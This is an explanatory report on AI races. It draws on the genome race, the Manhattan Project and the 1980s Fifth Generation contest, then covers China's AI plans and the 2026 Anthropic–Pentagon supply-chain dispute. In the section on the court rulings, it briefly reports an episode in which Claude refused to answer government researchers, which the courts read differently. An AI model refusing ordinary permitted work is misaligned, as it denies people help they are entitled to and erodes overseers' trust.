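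Williams acknowledges that scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on others instead. If so, the total loss to research was smaller than her figures imply. She also compares what happened with a world in which Celera's genes were free from the start. Without Celera, most of those genes might not have been available to anyone in 2001. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* (2011) notes that Celera may have increased innovation overall if it sped up the public project. Williams's results therefore support paying a company to release its findings more than they support keeping companies out of the race. A government could have bought Celera's rights in 2001 and made the data free at once.

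### Why neither side took everything

Celera had a lead on about 6% of genes, and everyone knew that the lead would last two years at most. Amgen, Novartis and Pharmacia Upjohn still subscribed to its data, although they knew it would soon be free. As Venter explained, "They didn't want to wait for it". But Celera could not stop a well-funded competitor from sequencing the same genome and giving the data away. Patents might have lasted longer, but most of Celera's many applications failed.

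The public scientists could also bear to come second. They stood to lose credit and perhaps some of their funding, but they would still have had a genome to study if they could get access to it. In the basic race model, enmity was well below 1, and much of it came from the fear that Celera would own the result. The public project reduced that fear each day by posting its new sequences.

A tie was possible because "finished" had no fixed meaning, so the two sides could announce their incomplete drafts at the same ceremony. Both had reasons to accept one. The public project avoided a defeat that might have made Congress ask why it was paying for the work, and Celera gained scientific standing alongside a much larger institution. An AI race would be harder to end in a tie if the first working system gave its owner the power to stop everyone else.

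Celera's business of selling genome data was short-lived. The company moved into drugs and diagnostic tests, and in 2005 it gave its human sequence data to the public database.

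## National programmes started for fear of a rival

The public genome scientists knew that Celera existed and roughly what it was doing. A government that fears a secret foreign programme knows much less, and it may start racing a rival that isn't competing. The United States started the Manhattan Project for fear of a German bomb, and it funded a military AI programme in the 1980s partly for fear of Japanese computers. Both rivals turned out to be far weaker than they had looked. Specialists disagree about whether the United States is now making the same mistake about China.

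### The race against Germany

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, and it gained uranium mines when it took over Czech territory. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner quoted in *Are you really in a race?*, writes that there seemed to be no reason Germany shouldn't stay ahead. Many of the physicists who raised the alarm had fled Europe and understood the danger of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb.

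The US government took longer to worry. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, in a letter the physicist Leo Szilard helped write. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which spent $6,000, according to *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush* (Blank, 2023). Scientists lobbied for two years before the government committed itself. A 1941 British study that concluded a bomb was feasible helped persuade Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research. Roosevelt approved a full-scale effort in June 1942.

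Germany decided against a bomb programme in the same month, and neither government knew of the other's decision. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

The Allies found out more than two years later. A scientific intelligence mission called Alsos followed the armies across Europe, and in late November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, reached Strasbourg and read the papers of a leading German physicist. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of building one soon. His superiors wanted more proof. *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025) describes how the former baseball player Moe Berg posed as a physics student to attend a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich on 18 December. By most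 accounts Berg carried a pistol and was to shoot Heisenberg if the lecture suggested that a bomb was close. In April 1945 Alsos found the main German experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch.

### Why the Americans carried on

Germany's weakness removed the reason many scientists had joined the atomic bomb project, but the government still had reasons to continue. By the end of 1944 the United States had built most of the plants and was still fighting Japan. As early as May 1943, the committee that oversaw the project had discussed using the first bomb on the Japanese fleet, partly because the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode.

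Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory once he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. He appears to have been the only scientist to resign for that reason. Forty years later he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. Most often they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan, and some worried about their careers. Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in early 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. This is one man's memory of a dinner conversation, but it fits a general pattern in which large projects acquire new purposes and people find new reasons to stay.

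Secrecy made it harder for anyone to reconsider the Manhattan Project. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. Only a few congressional leaders knew what the money was for. Harry Truman, as a senator investigating waste in war spending, agreed to a request to leave the project alone. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after becoming president, and had to decide how to use a weapon that was nearly finished.

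In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition urging Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petition had to go through official channels, and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Soviet spies inside the project, meanwhile, had managed to pass information out despite its secrecy.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the American sprint did not deter Hitler in practice and brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. It still calls the scientists "surely right" to have pressed for the sprint in 1942, given what they knew. The decision to start was reasonable, but the failure to seriously review the project when its main justification disappeared is harder to defend.

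### Would the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

This project is also a test of whether people in a race will do safety work. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread around the Earth.

The answer depended on whether fusion would heat the air faster than the hot air lost energy as radiation. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out, however hot the explosion. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, soon concluded that the losses would be greater. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in detail, using assumptions that deliberately exaggerated the danger, and reached the same result.

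According to a well-known story from an interview published in 1959, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been above three in a million. No known calculation supports the figure, and Bethe insisted that there had never been any chance.

So the scientists took the worst danger seriously, even while they believed they were racing Hitler. A disaster would have killed the winners too, and the precaution took little effort, because a few physicists could check the energy balance while everyone else carried on. The check didn't force anyone to choose between a six-month delay and a small chance of losing the war.

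The check had weaknesses. The detailed report is dated August 1946, a year after the first test, and it still recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. All the reviewers worked inside the project. Their conclusion was right, but American weapon designers made a serious error in a related calculation for the Castle Bravo test of 1954. They assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The bomb released about two and a half times the expected energy, and its fallout injured Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

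### Gibbons's objection to the comparison

American officials often invoke the Manhattan Project when they discuss AI. The Commission did so in its 2024 proposal, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the present race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks commentators have neglected who commands the technology, how its safety works, and what the Manhattan Project label implies. She wants the government to have time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, whereas the label is usually used to argue for the opposite.

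Gibbons finds the analogy useful in one respect. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. But a launch kills people directly within the hour, whereas most of the harm from a released model would come later, when other people misuse it.

Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that historical analogies tend to be comforting because everyone knows how the story ended. The Manhattan Project had a clear end point, a working product and a victory, and AI may have none of these. The American state also owned the bomb from the start, whereas private developers own frontier models. The comparison with 1942 is more useful as a warning about intelligence gathering. Uranium plants were enormous and hard to hide, yet the Allies took more than two years to discover that Germany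 had dropped out of the race.

### Japan's new computers and the Pentagon's reply

In the 1980s fear of a foreign rival led directly to an AI programme. In April 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry opened an institute to build what it called fifth-generation computers. Eight electronics companies lent engineers. The machines were to use many processors at once and to reason by logic as well as calculate. The planners hoped they would perform up to a billion logical steps a second, at least 10,000 times as many as existing machines, and be able to converse, translate and interpret pictures.

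The aims were civilian. Officials hoped to raise productivity, help an ageing population and end Japan's reputation for copying IBM, the American company that dominated the industry.

American advocates described the project as a threat. *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, warned that Japan could take the lead in the technology on which future national power would depend, and called for a national response. Feigenbaum was a leading expert in the field, and he had also co-founded companies that sold the kind of AI he was promoting.

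That October the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative, with a budget of $600 million for the first five years. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, used the Japanese challenge to help sell the plan to Congress. Japan's project had started earlier, so its officials had initially pointed to IBM instead. Both governments thus justified their spending by naming a foreign rival, although both rivals were civilian, one a company seeking customers and the other a government ministry.

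| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1982–1992, plus a short follow-up | 1983–1993 |
| Government spending | Over $400 million | About $1 billion |
| Military uses sought | None | A driverless scout vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and software to help naval commanders manage battles |
| Delivered | Parallel computers with up to 512 processors, and a programming language for them | Parallel computers, advances in speech recognition and computer vision, and planning software |
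| Not delivered | Conversation, translation and vision at anything like a human level | A general machine intelligence, or any of the three military systems in the form first imagined |

DARPA's planners imagined a vehicle that could eventually cross open country at up to 60 km/h. In its 1985 demonstration, the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at 3 km/h. The agency later shifted its money from AI towards faster computers. In Japan, ordinary workstations improved so quickly that few companies wanted the special machines, and the ministry eventually offered the software free.

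Neither side came close to building something dangerous, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a race makes people neglect the risk of a catastrophe. But some computer scientists objected on safety grounds. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman argued in 1984 that battle is full of situations nobody has foreseen, so software that had passed every test could still fail when commanders most needed it. They worried most about automated decisions in a nuclear crisis.

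The alarm also led Congress to relax antitrust law in 1984. American computer firms wanted to pool their research as Japanese firms did, and the change reduced the damages that such joint ventures could face. It was modest and unrelated to safety, but it shows how people can use a foreign rival as an argument for relaxing a rule at home.

The mistake was to treat an ambitious foreign plan as if it had already succeeded. The spending was still useful, since both countries trained researchers and learned to build parallel computers. One piece of American planning software helped to organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War.

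### China's plan of 2017

DeepMind, a subsidiary of the American company Google, helped prompt China's national AI plan. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* that the match made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its AI plan in July 2017. The plan called for the country to keep pace with the leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for military–civil fusion, in which companies, universities and the armed forces share technology. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to this document. In a sponsored article soon afterwards, the contractor Booz Allen and the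 think tank CSIS compared the contest with the space race.

China's policy of military-civil fusion gives Chinese companies less room to refuse the armed forces than American companies have, at least formally. The PLA already buys from private firms and uses DeepSeek's models. In January 2025 the Pentagon put Tencent, which runs China's main messaging service, on its list of Chinese military companies. Tencent called the listing a mistake. But a company can sell to an army without running the army's AI programme. OpenAI and Google have both put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks without becoming military laboratories.

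### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who wrote the paper, see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no public statements or conduct suggesting that Beijing is trying to get there first. They note that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips for China.

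Official Chinese documents mostly support those who doubt that China is racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, the state's most detailed AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and Transformer reports that the five-year plan of March 2026 contains only a promise to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. The state has also not pooled its computing power, as a serious national AGI project would probably require.

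Chinese officials' priority is getting AI widely used. The AI+ targets call for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, a South Korean report. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials intent on wide domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this priority partly to policy and partly to industry constraints. Chinese developers have too few advanced chips, which gives them good reason to compete on efficiency, though that reason might disappear if they got enough.

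The best evidence on the other side comes from companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in September 2025 of going on to superintelligence. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called it "a very plain idea" that AI should improve itself. The post describes Chinese developers as convinced of AGI but not yet of superintelligence.

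Chinese AI companies' budgets are growing too. Transformer calls Chinese investment a fraction of the West's, but its example is a small company, Zhipu, which had raised roughly $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. OhmyNews reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may raise its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, about what Meta spent in 2025. Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 176% higher than a year earlier. Much of this money probably pays for serving users, since use of ByteDance's chatbot nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, but data centres built for customers can also train models.

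The Chinese government also shows signs of interest in AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, which suggests that they consider these researchers strategically important. In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, could threaten human survival, but it didn't call for slowing down. A government that takes this possibility seriously might become more careful, or might decide that it has to get there first. A few days after the article appeared, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of their meeting gives little detail.

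The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) presents China as investing in talent and funding research steadily in a race for AI that will revolutionise warfare. But a country that wanted only economic growth would make the same investments.

The evidence shows Chinese companies trying to build AGI and a state pushing hard for AI in general, but not a state crash programme to build AGI. The lack of public announcements doesn't rule one out, because the Manhattan Project was kept secret too. A shortage of chips makes a large secret project less likely, but Chinese policy could change faster than foreign analysts noticed.

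### How a claim can make itself true

Rendall and his co-authors warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story that there is a race becomes widely accepted. The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues shows how little suspicion this might take. In the earlier example where mutual restraint is possible, the danger of racing, c, is 25 and the gain from accelerating alone, g, is 16. A country then does better by 9 if it holds back rather than races when its rival is holding back, but better by 16 if it races when its rival is racing.

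Suppose a government doesn't know whether its rival is racing, and puts the probability at q. Holding back is then better only if (1 − q) × 9 is greater than q × 16, which means q must be below 0.36. The general threshold is 1 − g/c. At an estimate of 40%, the government would race even though it thought its rival was probably holding back. If lobbying or a bad intelligence report raised its estimate from 30% to 40%, it would start racing although nothing had changed abroad. The rival would then face a real race and have the same reason to join.

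Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, sees this trade-off in American rhetoric, which wins government support for AI but also gives China an incentive to race. Bigger claims about what AI will deliver strengthen that incentive. According to the commentary in AI Frontiers, if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing argue, then China could rationally treat an American project to build it as a threat to its existence.

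There is a little evidence of this effect in China. In the summer of 2025, the White House published an AI plan that opened by describing a race for global dominance. The researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, but it matches the model's prediction.

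In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern doubts that winning would achieve much. A country could easily win if no other country were racing, but its lead might last a year or two. Unless it had a plan for that time, its rivals would catch up, now fully convinced that they had to.

### Who gains from the alarm

Claims of a race with a rival help companies that want public money. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that prepared data for AI training and had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company, OpenAI, would need billions of dollars of public money to match it.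 One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Investors can profit too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on beating China, then started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He may simply have invested according to his beliefs.

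Companies cite the threat from China in support of opposite policies. Anthropic cites it in arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, which would also hold back some of its competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Since each position suits the company's own business, the threat itself is probably not what decides their policies.

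Critics have interests as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also backed CSET and RAND, whose ideas helped shape the Biden administration's approach to China. These interests don't settle whether the rivalry is real, since a contractor can be right about a threat it profits from.

### How race claims weaken regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the usual argument that a country must give up safety rules to win. The argument holds only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down a great deal, and the lead adds more to national security than the missing safeguards take away.

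Abiri rejects all three. On the first, he reports that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals copy each advance within months, a country that gives up its safeguards gains only a brief advantage. On the second, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. But much of the research behind this concerns environmental regulation, where firms could respond by inventing cleaner products. It is less clear that a company would recover the cost of a three-month test of a frontier model.

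Qian disputes the same argument on different grounds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She says evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, and that people overlook this because they mistake China's ambitions and resources for capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

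Abiri's shrinking gap and Qian's persistent one come from different periods and measures, and are hard to reconcile. But either would weaken the case for deregulation. If the lead is secure, the United States has room for some caution, and little is gained by rushing if the lead vanishes within months. The race argument is strongest between these cases, when the lead is small but very valuable.

Politicians and companies have used fear of China to argue against regulating AI. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states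 from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters again warned of losing to China. The Senate removed the measure 99 to 1. That September Newsom signed the transparency law that now covers internal use of frontier models.

The claim has been most effective inside the executive branch, while legislators have been harder to persuade. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day in office. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said the release of DeepSeek's R1 model that same day showed Trump had been right to revoke it.

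### When the rival is real

People who defend acting on such fears can accept most of this history and still disagree with the conclusion, because a government that always waited for proof would sometimes get it too late. The scientists of 1942 overestimated Germany's progress, but if they had underestimated it, Hitler might have had the only atomic bomb. Some rivals are also real. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, years earlier than many American officials had expected.

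Dario Amodei supports slowing AI development, but only by as much as the American lead allows, because he thinks projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead could make AI safer, since the leader could use part of it to work on alignment and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength.

Rendall and his co-authors reply that this plan depends on several things going right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or lose a conflict without doing more damage than the United States could bear. The American government would have to use its lead to work on safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. An American monopoly might also empower a dictator in the United States.

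The reply is weaker against Amodei, who wants the lead in order to slow down, not to dictate terms. His difficulty is deciding when the lead is large enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted the United States further ahead before it slowed down how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

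## When the military is customer and rival at once

While Dario Amodei was arguing about how large a lead over China would be enough, his company, Anthropic, was fighting the Pentagon over who decides what Anthropic's models may do. This was a struggle over control, since the two weren't racing to build the same system. But the Pentagon depended on a model it didn't own, and when it couldn't get the terms it wanted, it set about replacing Anthropic.

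The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California is the fullest public account. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic and described the basic facts as undisputed. A second court drew very different conclusions from much the same record.

### A contract with two exceptions

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, with a usage policy that was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

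These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude Gov, so it would probably never find out if an officer broke the rules. It also couldn't alter the model or shut it down once the military had it.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum then extended this condition to all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

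Amodei objected to autonomous weapons and to surveillance for different reasons. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons on its own, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, for example, and a capable model could match millions of them to names and acquaintances. Better models would weaken his objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen his objection to surveillance.

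The American raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 made things worse. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, which supplied Claude to the military, whether Claude had been used in the raid, and had asked in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations beyond routine technical matters. Lin's order mentions an incident of this kind without naming the operation, and records that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

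### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin points out that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

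Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide such access. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth then ordered the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him the power to impose that ban.

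OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that OpenAI would put its models on the classified network, and that Elon Musk's xAI had also reached a deal for classified work. OpenAI said its contract barred using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for certain high-stakes automated decisions. The models would run only in the cloud, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would work alongside officials.

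The wording may partly explain why the Pentagon accepted these limits hours after punishing Anthropic for similar ones. Sam Altman's first announcement promised "human responsibility for the use of force", which is close to existing Pentagon policy and doesn't rule out autonomous weapons. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Anthropic had also received an offer containing some of its own language, but that Anthropic believed the department could set the restrictions aside when it saw fit. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo, but this is weak evidence because he was a competitor who had just lost the customer. Personal and political hostility may have mattered as much as the wording.

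OpenAI has since repeated its limits in a July statement of principles, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nobody outside the classified network can check how those limits work.

### From designation to replacement

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two laws. Its case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, who had been negotiating the contract. Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" and warned of back doors. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No agreement followed, and on 9 March Anthropic filed suits in California and Washington, D.C.

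The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude. On 17 March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

In May, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies covering their AI and infrastructure "for lawful operational use" on classified networks. DefenseScoop couldn't establish whether all eight already had permission to operate there. Michael said the Pentagon had learned that one partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted", so it had sought several suppliers, with both proprietary and open models.

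### Is the Pentagon training its own model?

Stanley said the Pentagon was bringing several language models into "government-owned environments", and Bloomberg described this as work to "develop alternatives" to Anthropic's tools. An environment in this sense is a set of computers and networks with rules about who may use them. The government can own these and run somebody else's model on them, so Stanley's statement doesn't necessarily mean the Pentagon was building a rival to Claude.

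| Arrangement | Who trains the model | What the Pentagon controls |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model used through the developer's cloud service | The developer | Its own accounts and data |
| Commercial model installed on a classified network | The developer | The network, the users and the installed copy |
| Open-weight model, adapted for military work | The developer, with further training by the Pentagon or a contractor | A copy that it can keep and alter |
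| New frontier model | The Pentagon | Everything, including the next version |

The public evidence fits the second and third rows. Stanley's office was working to install a different model, and the May agreements cover deploying what companies have already built. No published evidence shows the Pentagon training a frontier model from scratch. It may well be adapting existing models with military data, which is far cheaper.

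According to Lin's order, a deployed copy of Claude doesn't change, and Anthropic can't update it remotely. To get a better version, the Pentagon has to install a newly trained model, so it depends on Anthropic mainly for future models. That dependence gives Anthropic more power in a race, when the Pentagon's copy may be out of date within months, than it would if AI advanced slowly and a customer with a good copy could ignore its supplier for years.

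An open-weight model reduces this dependence, but the Pentagon would still need someone to train its successor.

### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, pending a full ruling. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war.

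On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair hearing. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Both rulings can stand because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
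| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |
| Position at the start of December 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

The judges also disagreed about the officials' motive. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court found that they acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

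Lin and the appeals court majority also read the evidence of unreliability differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the appeals court relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency. The majority saw this as a sign of what could happen in battle. Lin discussed what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and saw a minor technical fault. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

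The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because, since 2018, it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

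In the meantime, the Pentagon can order contractors to stop using Claude on defence contracts, but the injunction stops it from enforcing Hegseth's wider boycott. Asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said, "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions are broader than the two restrictions in Lin's account of the negotiations, and Michael didn't explain the difference.

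### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The best argument for the Pentagon is that it is democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If a developer can forbid lawful operations, a private person who answers to shareholders is making part of the country's defence policy.

The official who spoke to Axios said that the boundaries of "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons" were unclear, and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate every case. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If that is accurate, the arrangement would work poorly in a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business,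 but objects that a supplier the military can't do without kept control over lawful uses.

Anthropic replied that it had never tried to direct particular operations. It claimed to know how its models fail, much as an aircraft maker knows the speed at which a wing breaks. It also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that sells to the state can normally still refuse a job, and weapons that misfire endanger soldiers even when the order to use them is lawful.

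Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do. The Pentagon could answer that the principle mattered more than the two uses, because a supplier that won one exception might ask for others.

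The democratic argument justifies finding another supplier, but not punishing the one that refused. Lin's ruling is persuasive on this point. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so it could have changed suppliers without a boycott that reached companies' civilian business with Anthropic.

Anthropic's position also has a weakness. The company chose to take on classified work, then objected to a condition that its customer considered basic. It could have stayed out, as some of its engineers might have preferred. A company can defend its right to refuse more easily before the armed forces rely on its product than during a war.

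### What the state can do to a developer

An AI developer excluded by the state can lose far more than its government contracts. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" because so many of its customers also sell to the government. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract.

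So far the damage looks survivable. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors knew about the September ruling by then. But Lin's injunction had protected the company since March, so its success is weak evidence of what the full boycott would have done. A smaller developer might not have lasted long enough to win in court.

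Hegseth's other threat was compulsion. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a company that wilfully refuses a priority order from the government commits a crime. Presidents have used the act for goods ranging from weapons to medical supplies, and in 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering powers to require developers to report on their most powerful models.

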